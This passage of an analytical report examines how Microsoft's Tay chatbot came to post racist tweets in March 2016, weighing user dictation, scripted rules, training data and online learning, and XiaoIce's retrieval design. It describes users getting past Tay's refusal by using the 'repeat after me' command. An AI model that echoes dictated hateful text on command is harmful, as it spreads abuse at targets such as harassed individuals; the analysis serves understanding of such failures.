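# What Microsoft's Tay Learned and What It Merely Repeated in 2016

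## What Tay was and what happened in March 2016

Tay was a chatbot, a program that holds conversations in writing. Microsoft released it to the American public on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist and antisemitic messages on Twitter. How much Tay learned from its users is harder to establish than the popular account, that the internet taught it to hate, suggests. Some journalists doubted that account within a day, because users could make Tay post any sentence by typing "repeat after me". Others suspected that the material Microsoft had used to build the bot was to blame.

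### The product and the promise

Microsoft's Technology and Research group built Tay with the team behind the Bing search engine. Kati London, the researcher who led the development, told BuzzFeed News at the launch that Tay was "really designed to be entertainment". Microsoft also said on Tay's website that the bot's purpose was to "experiment with and conduct research on conversational understanding" (quoted in Snopes, 2016). The company aimed Tay at Americans aged 18 to 24, whom it described as the dominant users of mobile chat services in the US, and gave the bot the slang and manner of a 19-year-old woman.

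People could talk to Tay on Twitter (@TayandYou) and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. It also had a presence on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat, according to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), a study of how Twitter users reacted to Tay, lists some of its functions: telling jokes, sharing horoscopes, playing games such as Two Truths and a Lie, and commenting on selfies that users sent in.

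Microsoft had some reason to expect a success. Its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce, which dates from 2014, had about 40 million users by its own count. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, described Tay in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) as a first attempt to find out whether such a bot would captivate people in a very different culture. He also wrote that the team had built in a lot of filtering and had stress-tested the bot before launch.

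The widely quoted line "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" came from Tay's website. Microsoft could have meant at least three things by it.

One meaning of "smarter" is personalisation. The sentence on the website continued "so the experience can be more personalized for you", and London similarly explained "smarter" as how well Tay could speak "to you". CIO reported that the bot would keep track of a user's nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status. If Tay learned only in this way, a user who sent it abuse would have spoiled only his own conversations with it.

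Another possibility is that Microsoft's staff would do the learning. A spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the company would evolve the experience "based on what they are seeing as people chat with her more". That could describe engineers reading the logs and improving the program over weeks. Microsoft also said it might keep anonymised conversations for up to a year.

The third possibility is that users' messages went automatically into a shared store that Tay drew on to answer everyone. Only this would have let one group of users corrupt the replies other people received within hours and without Microsoft's help. The slogan doesn't show which of the three Microsoft had built, and a product could combine them. When BuzzFeed News asked how Tay improved, London answered that this was "part of the special sauce". Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By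 Artificial Intelligence*, also reported that the company had not detailed the techniques behind Tay.

### The sixteen hours

Tay's first tweet, on the morning of 23 March, was a cheerful greeting to the world. Early coverage was mostly amused. Slate (2016) found that day that the replies ranged from witty to nonsensical to "wildly inappropriate", and counted a lot of flirting among the inappropriate ones. Doug Dawson, a Microsoft spokesman, acknowledged rough edges and told the magazine that "you have to start somewhere".

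Within hours, users had steered their conversations with Tay towards race and politics, and the account was posting tweets that praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust and called for genocide. It also directed a sexual insult at Zoë Quinn, a game developer who had already been the target of a long campaign of online harassment. Shortly after midnight on 24 March, Tay signed off with a tweet about needing sleep. A banner on the bot's homepage read "Going offline for a while to absorb it all", according to Hernandez (2016) in *Microsoft Silences Its Tay AI Chatbot After Racist Rants*. That morning Microsoft was deleting many of the most offensive tweets and, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, had blocked users who provoked them.

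By then the account had sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). Neff and Nagy give about 93,000 for the end of April; deletions may explain the difference. The higher figure is roughly 100 tweets a minute over 16 hours. Hardly anyone can have read more than a fraction of them, and the famous ones are those somebody found shocking enough to copy, so they are a poor guide to what Tay usually posted. Quartz found most of the non-hateful tweets funny, if confusing. Tay kept asking people for selfies and professing its love for everyone.

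In an apology published on 25 March, Lee blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Five days later, Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on while testing it. The bot flooded its followers' feeds with one repeated sentence, as Fortune (2016) reported, before the company made the account private. Snopes found on 31 March that the public could no longer see any of Tay's tweets. The record of what happened on 23 March therefore consists largely of what other people had copied by then.

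### Four routes to the same tweet

From the start, some explanations said Tay had learned offensive language from users and others said it had repeated what users told it to say, and people often confused the two. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* said that the internet had fed Tay hateful language until the bot began to repeat it "on her own". It then named the "repeat after me" game as a key flaw, although in that game Tay repeated text on command. Microsoft's comments to the press also pointed to both explanations. In one statement of 24 March the company wrote that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate"; in another it complained that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". Walker (2016), writing for the magazine Reason on the same day, treated the command and Tay's learning from its conversations as separate problems.

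An offensive sentence could have reached Tay's feed by any of four routes, so two explanations are still too few. To see how the routes differ, suppose that Tay tweets "pineapple ruins every pizza" at three in the afternoon on 23 March.

A user could dictate a tweet to Tay by sending the repeat command, "repeat after me", followed by the words to post. If those words were "pineapple ruins every pizza", Tay would post them. In this report, a dictated tweet is one whose wording a user supplied this way, and an undictated tweet is a reply made without a repeat command, wherever its words came from. A programmer may have written the command as a rule, but the user supplied the words Tay posted in response to it.

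A fixed rule or template may have produced it. For example, someone at Microsoft could have written a rule before the launch to answer any message containing "pineapple" with "pineapple ruins every pizza". A template is a rule with a blank to fill, so "[food] ruins every pizza" could give one user a sentence about pineapple and another a sentence about anchovies. Templates can repeat users' own words, which makes them easy to mistake for learning. Neff and Nagy reprint a 1972 conversation between two early chatbots, Parry and Eliza. When Parry said "You should pay more attention", Eliza answered "Suppose you should pay more attention". Eliza could not learn from a conversation, and one of its rules had simply added "Suppose" to the start of Parry's sentence.

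The sentence may have come from pre-launch data, the public text and staff-written lines from which Microsoft built Tay before release. For example, Microsoft might have collected a complaint about pineapple that someone posted on a public website in 2014, and the software might have selected it as a reply when a user asked Tay about pineapple two years later. Microsoft said that anonymised public data was Tay's primary source, and that the staff who wrote material for it included improvisational comedians. This route is hard to separate from the previous one, because a comedian's joke could be stored in a general pool of possible replies or tied to a rule that uses it to answer one particular question.

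Or Tay may have picked up the sentence from a user after the launch. For example, one user might tell Tay that pineapple ruins every pizza, and the system might store the remark and repeat it hours later when a stranger asks what Tay thinks of pineapple. This is reuse, in which text from one user later appears in a reply to another user who did not ask for it. The technology blog Ftrain described Tay as working this way, copying bits of what people wrote into a database of stock phrases and later parroting them to others.

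### Why a screenshot cannot settle it

In all four cases, the tweet has the same four words and the same account name, so a reader can't tell from a screenshot alone which case it was.

A screenshot that includes the user's previous message is more useful, because it may show the repeat command. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* used this kind of evidence to conclude that one of the calls for genocide was probably dictated, but warned that this was not true of every offensive tweet. The Verge pointed to an exchange in which a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay mentioned Hitler in its answer. No repeat command preceded the answer, which rules out dictation but not the other three routes. An answer that came from a rule, an old web page or another user's remark that morning would look the same in a screenshot.

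Getting further requires evidence from outside the conversation. If Tay was following a fixed rule, many different users should have received the same words, or the same frame, from the first hour onwards. If the sentence came from pre-launch data, it or something close to it may still be on the public web with a date before 23 March. Evidence of reuse would be an earlier message to Tay from a different user with the same wording, and preferably some sign that Tay had answered the same question differently before that message arrived.

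None of these checks is conclusive. A program that draws on a stock of old replies may also give many users the same one. Popular slogans, common insults and conspiracy theories can easily appear in both the old data and that morning's messages. Users could also write to Tay privately, through Twitter direct messages, Kik and GroupMe, so failing to find a public message with the right words does not show that nobody sent one.

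The remedy depends on where the offensive text came from. A company can stop dictation by removing the command, fix a bad rule by rewriting it, and fix bad source text by cleaning it. Reuse calls for some check on what the system takes in from its users. A filter on outgoing tweets would have caught some offensive language whatever its origin. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quotes the analyst Azeem Azhar, who suggested a blacklist of terms at the time. But because such a filter ignores where a sentence came from, it can't show whether the bot had learned it.

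### Which routes count as learning

Dictation alone involves no learning. After a user dictates a tweet about pineapple, Tay answers the next question about pizza exactly as it would have before, unless the dictated text is put to some further use. A fixed rule involves no learning by the program either, because a person decided on the response in advance.

When software extracts patterns from a large body of text, researchers call that learning. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* describes Tay's grasp of language as the product of such training on public data and the comedians' material. If that data contained hateful text and Tay absorbed it, then Tay did learn something hateful, but it did so before release, from text that Microsoft had chosen to collect. In that case, users on 23 March could have prompted the bot to express what it had already learned.

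The popular story is true only if Tay learned online, meaning that data it received while in use changed its later behaviour. In Tay's tweets, online learning would appear as reuse. This is a modest kind of learning, since a program can store a sentence and later return it in answer to a related question without forming any view about pizza or Jews. But the program has still changed, because the second user gets an answer that would not have existed without the first user's sentence.

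Online learning can also happen without reuse. A bot that stores a user's nickname has learned something from that user, though nobody else will notice. A bot might also keep the same stock of replies all day but change how often it uses each one, depending on how people react. That would leave very little trace in the tweets, so a failure to find reuse would weaken, but not refute, the case that Tay learned from its users.

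A system might also learn from repetition, by storing a dictated sentence and later sending it to someone else. BuzzFeed News implied that Tay did this when it wrote that trolls used the repeat game to manipulate Tay "into learning hate speech". That is possible, but the dictated tweet is not evidence of it. The evidence would have to be a second tweet with the same or nearly the same words, sent to someone who had not asked for them.

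## How Tay put its replies together

The way Tay's software stored and chose its replies determined whether one user's sentence could turn up in a reply to another. Microsoft never published the design, so outsiders have had to rely on a few sentences from the bot's website, Microsoft's later disclosures about its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce, and guesses from Tay's behaviour. Press accounts in 2016 often failed to distinguish between these sources, although the guesses are much less trustworthy than the rest.

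### What Microsoft disclosed

The fullest official description was on the "about" page of Tay's website, tay.ai. Microsoft wrote there that it had built Tay "by mining relevant public data and by using AI and editorial". "Editorial" meant lines written by staff, including the improvisational comedians. Microsoft also wrote there that Tay's developers had "modeled, cleaned and filtered" the public data, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Microsoft's New AI Chatbot Speaks Like a Teen*.

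Microsoft did not name the sites it had mined or explain what made data relevant. "Cleaned and filtered" could mean anything from removing spelling mistakes to removing slurs. "Modeled" is even vaguer. The engineers could have trained software to write new sentences that resembled the data, or to choose the existing sentence that best answered a message. CNNMoney (2016) attributed to Microsoft the claim that Tay's responses came from mining public data. This fits the second reading slightly better, but it is weak evidence because it was a journalist's paraphrase. Microsoft's own phrase "a machine learning project", in a statement reprinted by Fortune (2016), fits either reading.

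It is hard to tell which of Tay's lines the comedians wrote. A BuzzFeed News reporter who tried Tay for a week before the launch received the line "If it's textable, its sextable — but be respectable", which reads like a joke written in advance. When he complained of FOMO, the fear of missing out, Tay answered "The fomo is so real". That could have come from social media, or from a template that could take other words in place of "fomo".

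Microsoft said that Tay might use personal details people gave it, such as a nickname or favourite food, to "search on your behalf" or to build a "simple profile", which users could ask the company to delete. Inverse's *5 Big Questions About Tay, Microsoft's Failed A.I. Twitter Chatbot* (2016) reports that Microsoft said it kept anonymised conversations to improve the service. But a company can store conversations for its engineers to study without giving the bot access to them. A spokeswoman told CNNMoney that whatever Tay learned would "inform future products", which sounds more like engineers using the data than a program updating itself.

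Besides Two Truths and a Lie, Tay could play "would you rather" and tell stories, according to Business Insider's *Microsoft just launched an artificial intelligence bot for teens* (2016). It also sent people emoticons whose meaning they had to guess, as CIO's *Microsoft's Millennial Twitter chatbot is both totes cringey and epically awesome* reported. Given a photograph, it could circle a face and post a caption over it. A game that runs over several turns requires the software to remember at least the last few messages, so Tay must have had some short-term memory. That memory seems to have been limited, since the BuzzFeed News reporter found Tay reasonably good at games with one player but poor in groups, where it struggled to work out who was speaking to whom.

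### How XiaoIce finds a reply

Neff and Nagy write that Tay used the technology behind XiaoIce. They describe both bots as storing past conversations, searching them and ranking the possible answers. They base their account of the method on an article by Yongdong Wang, who headed the Microsoft division responsible for XiaoIce. In Nautilus' *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (2016), published two months before Tay's launch, Wang explained that any conversation between two people has quite possibly had a similar predecessor, which the software only has to find. A month earlier, China Daily's *Hello, is it me you're looking for?* (2015) had given much the same description of XiaoIce, saying that it looks for similar questions in data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and picks the most fitting answer people have given online.

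This makes XiaoIce, at its core, a retrieval chatbot, which answers by finding and ranking stored replies instead of composing new sentences. Four Microsoft employees later described the procedure in detail in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018).

Microsoft first builds a store of messages, each paired with a reply somebody gave to it, from social networks, forums, bulletin boards and the comments under news articles. After XiaoIce's release in May 2014, the company also began adding pairs from the bot's own conversations with users. Filters then remove personal information, garbled text, spelling mistakes and inappropriate content, along with replies that do not suit XiaoIce's character, an affectionate 18-year-old girl with a sense of humour. An index makes the remaining pairs searchable.

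The software first rewrites the user's message so that it makes sense by itself. If the conversation is about a singer called Ashin and the user writes "I don't like him", "him" becomes "Ashin". The software then searches the store for old messages that resemble the new one, partly by matching keywords and partly with a trained measure of similarity in meaning. It takes up to 400 of the replies attached to those old messages as candidates.

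A ranking program scores every candidate on several criteria, including how well the reply fits the user's message and the conversation so far, and how closely the old message resembles the new one. XiaoIce's developers trained this program on examples that people had graded from 0 to 2. For the message "I did not pass the exam", the reply "It depends on whom you compare against" scored 0, "Don't worry, try it next time" scored 1, and "At least you don't have to wonder if you can pass" scored 2.

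XiaoIce picks at random among the replies that score above a set threshold, rather than always sending the highest-scoring one. This helps explain why it can answer the same question differently. In Wang's example, a user asks XiaoIce three times in a row what it is doing. The bot first answers that it is chatting, then that it is also playing Minesweeper and applying a facial mask, and finally asks whether this is the only sentence the user knows.

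If Tay worked in a similar way, its contradictions are weaker evidence of learning than they appear. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reproduced two completely different opinions that Tay had tweeted about Caitlyn Jenner, a former Olympic athlete and transgender celebrity, and suggested that users' efforts had confused the bot. But a retrieval chatbot with one admiring and one hostile remark stored would contradict itself in the same way, without having learned anything from anyone that day.

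XiaoIce falls back on a line that staff have written in advance, such as "let us talk about something else", if the search finds nothing suitable, the system takes too long, or the user's message contains improper content.

Other parts of the software handle games, tasks and pictures. Many start when a user types a particular phrase, such as "Start tongue twister" for a tongue-twister game. Zhou and colleagues write that developers built most of these functions from hand-written procedures and reply templates. One method for pictures is again retrieval, in which the software finds up to three similar images in a collection from social networks and uses the comments people posted under them.

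### What may not have carried over to Tay

Tay probably inherited the retrieval method from XiaoIce, but the evidence is weaker than Neff and Nagy's wording suggests. They explicitly say that they do not try to show Tay's inner workings, and Wang was writing only about XiaoIce. Peter Lee of Microsoft presented Tay as a successor to XiaoIce, but he was talking about the idea of such a bot and its hoped-for popularity, which does not establish that the two shared code. Zhou and colleagues list the countries where each generation of XiaoIce was available. The list does not mention Tay, and it includes the United States only from August 2016, five months after Tay's release.

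Their chronology also shows that the 2018 design can't be applied unchanged to Tay in March 2016. XiaoIce had used retrieval since 2014 and gained image features in August 2015, so Tay's developers could have used both. XiaoIce did not get its neural response generator, which composes replies word by word, until August 2017, or its module for recognising users' emotions until July 2018. By 2018 the filtering and ranking both relied on the emotion module, so these steps must have worked somewhat differently in Tay's time, and the figure of 400 candidates may not apply either.

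Tay, as an experiment, may still have used a generator before XiaoIce did. Researchers were already working on the technique, and Zhou and colleagues describe a test, first published in 2016, of a generator on scripts from the comedies *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016) said Microsoft had probably trained Tay with neural networks, and the machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity made a similar guess. But Tay could have used a neural network without generating its own sentences, because a network can also measure how similar two existing sentences are. China Daily used the term "neural network" for XiaoIce in 2015, in the same passage that described the bot as looking up existing answers.

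XiaoIce's use of its own conversations is the feature most relevant to the question of learning. Wang reported in January 2016 that 26 percent of the data in XiaoIce's core chat software came from its chats with people, and announced that the bot had entered a "self-learning and self-growing loop". By 2018, according to Zhou and colleagues, XiaoIce drew 70 percent of its responses from its past conversations. The first figure is a share of the stored data and the second a share of the replies sent, so they do not show how fast the practice grew. Still, they are the best reason to think that Tay could have reused what its users wrote, since Microsoft had already built a bot that did so.

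Applying this to Tay is difficult for two reasons. First, XiaoIce had been talking with millions of people for well over a year before Wang wrote, while Tay had talked only with testers, so at launch its store must have consisted almost entirely of public data and lines written by staff. Second, neither Wang nor Zhou and colleagues say how long a conversation took to appear in the searchable store. If Microsoft updated the store once a week, XiaoIce's users would hardly have noticed the delay, but Tay could not have reused any of its users' sentences before it went offline after 16 hours.

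Several outsiders assumed that there was no such delay. Dennis Mortensen, the head of a company that made an automated scheduling assistant, told Wired that Tay probably drew on a body of text into which the system "injected new data on an ongoing basis", including users' exact conversations with the bot. He argued that a bot meant to talk about the weather or the day's news needed more than a fixed store of text. This is a good reason to use fresh data, but a weaker reason to take it from users, since Microsoft also owned a search engine. Zhou and colleagues describe a database of conversation topics for XiaoIce that Microsoft refreshes from internet forums, which would let a bot keep up with the news without learning from the person in the chat.

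Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, gave a different description in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016). He wrote that Tay incorporated users' text into its replies and tweets by "recording, slicing, and reassembling strings of words", which he thought hardly deserved to be called learning. Ftrain also wrote that Tay rearranged the bits of text it had copied. XiaoIce's retrieval, by contrast, returns stored replies whole. If Tay cut sentences up, a user's phrase could appear in a sentence nobody had written, and searching earlier messages for that sentence might not turn up the phrase's source. Hammond does not seem to have had inside information.

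### Signs of hand-written rules

There is better evidence that part of Tay ran on rule-based replies, fixed responses sent when a message matches a hand-written pattern. New America reports that Microsoft had prepared responses on some sensitive political topics, including the 2014 death of Eric Garner, a Black man, after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. Prepared responses protect a bot only on the topics somebody has thought of. Tay could therefore give careful replies about Garner and appalling ones about Hitler, and the careful replies don't show that it had picked up the appalling ones from users.

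Tay also kept answering after Microsoft had shut it down. When Inverse's reporter sent it a direct message, it immediately replied that it was seeing its engineers for a yearly update, or that it hoped they would not wipe it. Someone at Microsoft had almost certainly written these lines for the shutdown, since an offline bot would not be searching its store for a suitable remark. On launch day, Tay had told Gizmodo's reporter that it was getting a lot of tweets and asked him to move to direct messages. CIO described the same request, which looks scripted too.

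The repeat command probably belongs in this group. Alex Kantrowitz, the BuzzFeed News reporter who had tried Tay before its release, said in a radio interview carried by WRVO (2016) that Microsoft had programmed the bot with a repeat-after-me game. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* says it is not publicly known whether the capability was built in or learned. A built-in command seems more likely because many XiaoIce functions start with a set phrase. Some outsiders suggested that it was a rule in AIML (Artificial Intelligence Markup Language), a format for writing the pattern-and-response rules of older chatbots.

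When Tay accidentally came back online on 30 March, it got stuck on the sentence "You are too fast, please take a rest" and sent about 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, nearly three times its average rate on 23 March. Some people wondered whether hackers had taken over the account, in which case the sentence would not be evidence of how Tay's software worked. Neville Hobson, a blogger who followed the affair, quotes Quartz's report that the cause was Microsoft's own test.

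The sentence reads like a standard warning to users who send messages too quickly. Tay may have got stuck in a loop because it had begun to treat its own tweets as incoming messages, so that each warning counted as another message sent too quickly and set off the next. That is a guess, but the episode is hard to explain without a fixed reply of some kind. This warning would have been triggered by the speed of messages, whatever their content, so it doesn't help explain where Tay got its opinions.

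The tweets about Gamergate are harder to interpret. Gamergate was an online campaign, beginning in 2014, that harassed women in the video game industry. According to The Washington Post, some users made a sustained effort to teach Tay to support it. Tay told one of them "i think i do". It then started to answer questions about Gamergate with a couple of almost identical replies, including "Gamer Gate sux. All genders are equal and should be treated fairly."

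Repetition by itself proves little, since stored replies can recur too. OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot* reported on launch day that Tay sometimes repeated its responses. These replies suggest a rule because they were nearly the same, took a clear position and concerned a topic that Microsoft had good reason to worry about. Even if staff had written the rule before the launch, Tay could still have given the earlier reply "i think i do", because the user's message may not have contained the word that triggered the rule.

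The Washington Post instead thought that the team behind Tay, which included an editorial staff, had begun to steer the bot back towards what Microsoft had intended. Some of Tay's fans believed this too. According to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture, they complained that Microsoft's modifications had taken away Tay's ability to learn. Microsoft told the press on 24 March that it was "making some adjustments", but did not explain what they were or when they had begun.

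A few Microsoft editors could have taken over some of Tay's conversations about Gamergate, and a person who types the same answer several times may well vary it slightly. Staff can't have typed most of Tay's output, though, since it posted roughly 100 tweets a minute, and Wired reported that no human made the final decision on what it posted. They could also have added a new rule or a couple of stored replies while the bot was running. This seems the most likely explanation, since it accounts for both the change in Tay's answers and their near-identical wording without anyone having to answer strangers by hand. Either way, a Microsoft employee probably wrote "Gamer Gate sux", so the change in Tay's position is poor evidence that the bot was learning from its users, even though it happened publicly in the middle of the day.

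### Where a user's words could stay

Suppose again that a user tells Tay that pineapple ruins every pizza. How Tay could use the remark later depends on where the software stored it.

The most obvious place for Tay to have kept a user's remark is the memory of the current conversation. In XiaoIce, this memory starts empty each session and then stores each message and reply as text. With such a memory, Tay could bring up pineapple again with the same user a minute later. A stranger could read that exchange on Twitter, but Tay would not bring the remark into a separate conversation with him. Threads with several participants are a partial exception, because one person's words could affect the reply to another, particularly in a bot that had trouble telling speakers apart.

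A user's profile would last longer but hold much less. The fields Microsoft listed could hold a favourite food or a nickname, but hardly an opinion about pizza. A profile could still cause embarrassment if a user gave an insult as his nickname, because everyone on Twitter could see Tay address him by it. But Tay would call the next user by his own nickname, so one user's profile would not supply Tay's replies to anyone else unless the software mixed two people up.

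The shared store of replies is the most direct route from one user to another, but it passes on users' words only if the software saves them as replies. If Tay asks a user "what do you think of pizza?" and he answers "pineapple ruins every pizza", the software could store his answer as a reply to that question. A stranger who later asks Tay what it thinks of pizza might then receive the answer word for word. But the software might store only pairs in which the user wrote the message and Tay wrote the reply, in which case it would use users' sentences to find replies and Tay would never send them to anybody. Zhou and colleagues mention pairs from conversations between XiaoIce and its users but don't specify which side wrote the reply.

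Even the second arrangement could store users' words, because of the repeat command. When a user dictates "pineapple ruins every pizza", the software treats the sentence Tay posts as Tay's own reply. A system that stored Tay's replies for later use would store this one too, unless the developers had excluded the command's output or a filter caught it. Tay might then post the dictated sentence to a stranger who mentioned pineapple. Nothing Microsoft published shows whether Tay's store worked like this, or whether it took in new pairs at all during those 16 hours.

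The last place is the model's weights, the numbers a program adjusts during training, which determine its later behaviour. If Tay used a program that ranked stored replies, new weights would make it choose some of them more often, so a stranger might hear more complaints about food, all of them already in the store. A program that composes sentences could instead produce new complaints after its weights changed.

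Either would have required Microsoft to retrain Tay on users' messages within hours. XiaoIce's published design gives little reason to expect such fast retraining. Its developers trained the ranking program on 50,000 dialogues that people had labelled by hand, and the sentence generator on 50 million human dialogues. One remark about pineapple would have almost no effect among that many dialogues, though thousands of people repeating it might have some. A generator changed in this way could also insult pineapple in words that no user had written, so a search for the original message would find nothing.

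## Microsoft's explanation: a coordinated attack on a vulnerability

Only Microsoft had Tay's code and a full record of its conversations, including private ones, so its explanation ought to carry more weight than an outsider's guess. The company gave that explanation in three short statements over two days. It first emphasized Tay's learning, then an attack by users, and did not describe the flaw those users had supposedly attacked.

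### From learning to attack

By the morning of Thursday 24 March, some hours after Tay went offline, Microsoft was sending reporters a short statement that said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." A longer version, reprinted in Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*, adds that the responses were "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". The wording most naturally suggests that users had taught Tay bad things, but it also fits a bot that merely repeats what people dictate, because its responses would reflect its interactions just as closely.

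Ingram was still quoting that statement at 11:07 Eastern time. By early afternoon Microsoft had issued a new one, which TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline* printed in full. The new statement still called Tay a machine learning project but dropped the words "as it learns". Microsoft now said it had taken the bot offline because of "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

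On Friday Peter Lee published his apology on Microsoft's blog. He replaced the company's earlier terms "effort" and "commenting skills" with "attack" and "vulnerability". Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and he took full responsibility for not foreseeing it.

Lee used the verb "learn" several times in the post, always about Microsoft. The company had learned lessons from Tay, had expected to learn more from a larger audience, and would go on learning from its mistakes. He came closest to saying that the bot itself learned when he wrote that more interaction should have helped the AI "get better and better", and that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people". Neither remark establishes that what users wrote changed Tay's behaviour on 23 March, and engineers studying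 the logs could also have made the bot better over time.

The change of wording is not an admission that Tay had learned nothing. Whoever drafted the first statement may have reused language from the launch publicity before anyone had investigated. Lee wrote a day later and presumably knew more, but he was also defending Microsoft's reputation, and describing the incident as an attack puts more of the blame on outsiders than describing it as a fault in how the bot learns.

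Journalists continued to explain Tay's behavior as learning after Microsoft had stopped doing so. AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) quoted the "coordinated effort" statement, then explained in its own words that the software in such a project can evolve as people use it. Fortune (2016) reported Lee's apology and said that Tay had turned hostile "based on what it learned". Readers could easily have attributed both explanations to Microsoft.

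### The flaw Lee did not name

The Washington Post and BBC's *Tay* immediately noted that Lee had not specified what Microsoft overlooked. PCWorld reported, as many people assumed, that the flaw was the repeat command and that Tay also learned the phrases it repeated. Lee had confirmed neither claim.

He wrote of one "specific vulnerability", which his team was working to fix so that Tay could return. That sounds like something narrow, and the repeat command would fit. A design that put everything users wrote into a shared store of replies would be harder to describe that way, although a missing check on that store might qualify.

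Other evidence fits the repeat command less well. Lee apologised for offensive "words and images", and BuzzFeed News showed that some of the images came from users sending Tay a photograph of Hitler, whose face the bot captioned as it would any other. Removing the repeat command would not have prevented that. Microsoft's earlier phrase "commenting skills" might refer to commenting on pictures, though it could equally mean Tay's replies in general. The repeat command remains the best guess about what Lee meant by "vulnerability", but he may have used the word for several failures.

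Microsoft had a respectable reason to withhold details of the vulnerability in March 2016, since companies often avoid publishing a security flaw before they have fixed it, and Lee still hoped to bring Tay back. That reason lapsed when Microsoft gave up on Tay and replaced it with another chatbot, Zo. According to Gizmodo, Microsoft programmed Zo to avoid politics, race and religion. *Tay*, a podcast episode from the security company Cybereason, adds that Zo sometimes ended such conversations with "i'm better than u bye". Avoiding whole subjects would have helped against almost any weakness in Tay, so Zo's restrictions don't show which one Microsoft had found.

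### The case for Microsoft's account

Lee's claim that the company had taken precautions is believable. Besides the filtering and stress tests, he mentioned user studies with diverse groups. Sources at Microsoft confirmed to BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity "and the like".

An exchange reproduced by BuzzFeed News also supports his description of an attack on a weak point. A user tried to provoke Tay into an antisemitic remark, and Tay answered that it was not one to comment on such issues. The user then used the repeat command to get the remark he wanted. Something in Tay had handled the direct question, and the command bypassed it. "Exploited a vulnerability" is a fair description of that exchange, though it may not account for Tay's other offensive tweets.

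The stress tests are less reassuring than they sound. Lee wrote that their purpose was "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". A company can test thoroughly for that without having its staff try to make the bot praise Hitler. Lee also said that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse, but he gave no examples.

XiaoIce is the strongest part of Microsoft's defence. It had drawn on its users' conversations for well over a year by the time Microsoft released Tay, and BuzzFeed News noted that Microsoft's bots in China and Japan had never produced anything similar. Other accounts put XiaoIce's audience below Lee's figure of 40 million: Neff and Nagy give 20 million registered users, and GeekWire, reporting on a later book by Microsoft's president, gives six million. If a bot could take in text from even six million people without turning racist, Microsoft had grounds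 to think that Tay could too, and to look for the cause of the failure in what Tay's users did.

The usual objection is that XiaoIce operated under censorship. New America points out that speech is more restricted in China, and Cybereason thinks organised trolling unlikely there. But censorship cannot explain the good behaviour of the Japanese bot. Neff and Nagy mention that the Chinese networks were less public than Twitter, a difference that may matter more. Twitter gave anyone who got a bot to praise Hitler an audience and let strangers see how he did it, which a private chat does not. Lee called Twitter "the logical place" to reach a massive group of users, but its openness made XiaoIce's record a poor guide to what would happen there.

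### What people at Microsoft said later

Microsoft's leaders later said more about responsibility than about the flaw. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, discussed Tay soon afterwards while presenting new tools for bot developers. Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's rogue racist chatbot failed by its own standards* reports that he thought a bot should be trustworthy, inclusive and respectful. Shepherd's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO* reports that, at the London launch of his 2017 book *Hit Refresh*, Nadella said the episode had influenced Microsoft's design principles and the company needed to be able to "foresee these attacks". He used Lee's word, "attacks", but added no detail about how this one had worked.

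Lili Cheng was closer to the project, as director of the FUSE lab, where Tay was developed. According to an extract from an interview with her on Microsoft's website, Tay described a selfie of Cheng, then 51, as the "cougar in the room". She concluded that "more thought needs to be given to the humans who use [bots]", as quoted in Women of IxD's *Lili Cheng*, and spoke of conversation and social norms. This diagnosis is wider than a single vulnerability and puts more of the burden on the designers.

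Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote about Tay in *Tools and Weapons* (2019), co-written with Carol Ann Browne. He treated it largely as a lesson in the differences between China and the United States, and also described a complaint from Taylor Swift's lawyers about the bot's name. In GeekWire's summary of the book, "pranksters" on Twitter trained Tay to become a racist troll, and the affair showed the need for stronger safeguards. "Pranksters" is milder than "a coordinated attack". If the summary is accurate, Smith came closer than Lee to the popular story that Tay learned its racism from users. But "trained" may be GeekWire's word, and people also use it loosely to mean getting a machine to do something.

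An anonymous comment on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) is more technical but much less reliable. The commenter claimed to have worked on Tay in its early stages at Microsoft Research and to have left because of the project's direction. The commenter wrote that Tay had nothing to do with AI and was really a search engine, and that it was no more to blame than Google is for an offensive result after a "googlebomb", a campaign in which many people link to a page to push it up the search results.

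This fits what Microsoft published about how XiaoIce found stored replies, but anyone who had read about XiaoIce could have written it. The comparison to a googlebomb could also imply that Tay learned from its users. A googlebomb works because the search engine takes in what the public posts and changes its results accordingly. If Tay was vulnerable in the same way, its users had changed what it could find, which would be a simple kind of online learning. The commenter did not say whether the comparison went that far.

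None of these people named the vulnerability, so their accounts reveal little more than Lee's post about whether Tay learned. Lee's claim that the attack was coordinated is easier to check because some of the people involved discussed Tay on public forums at the time.

### What happened on the forums

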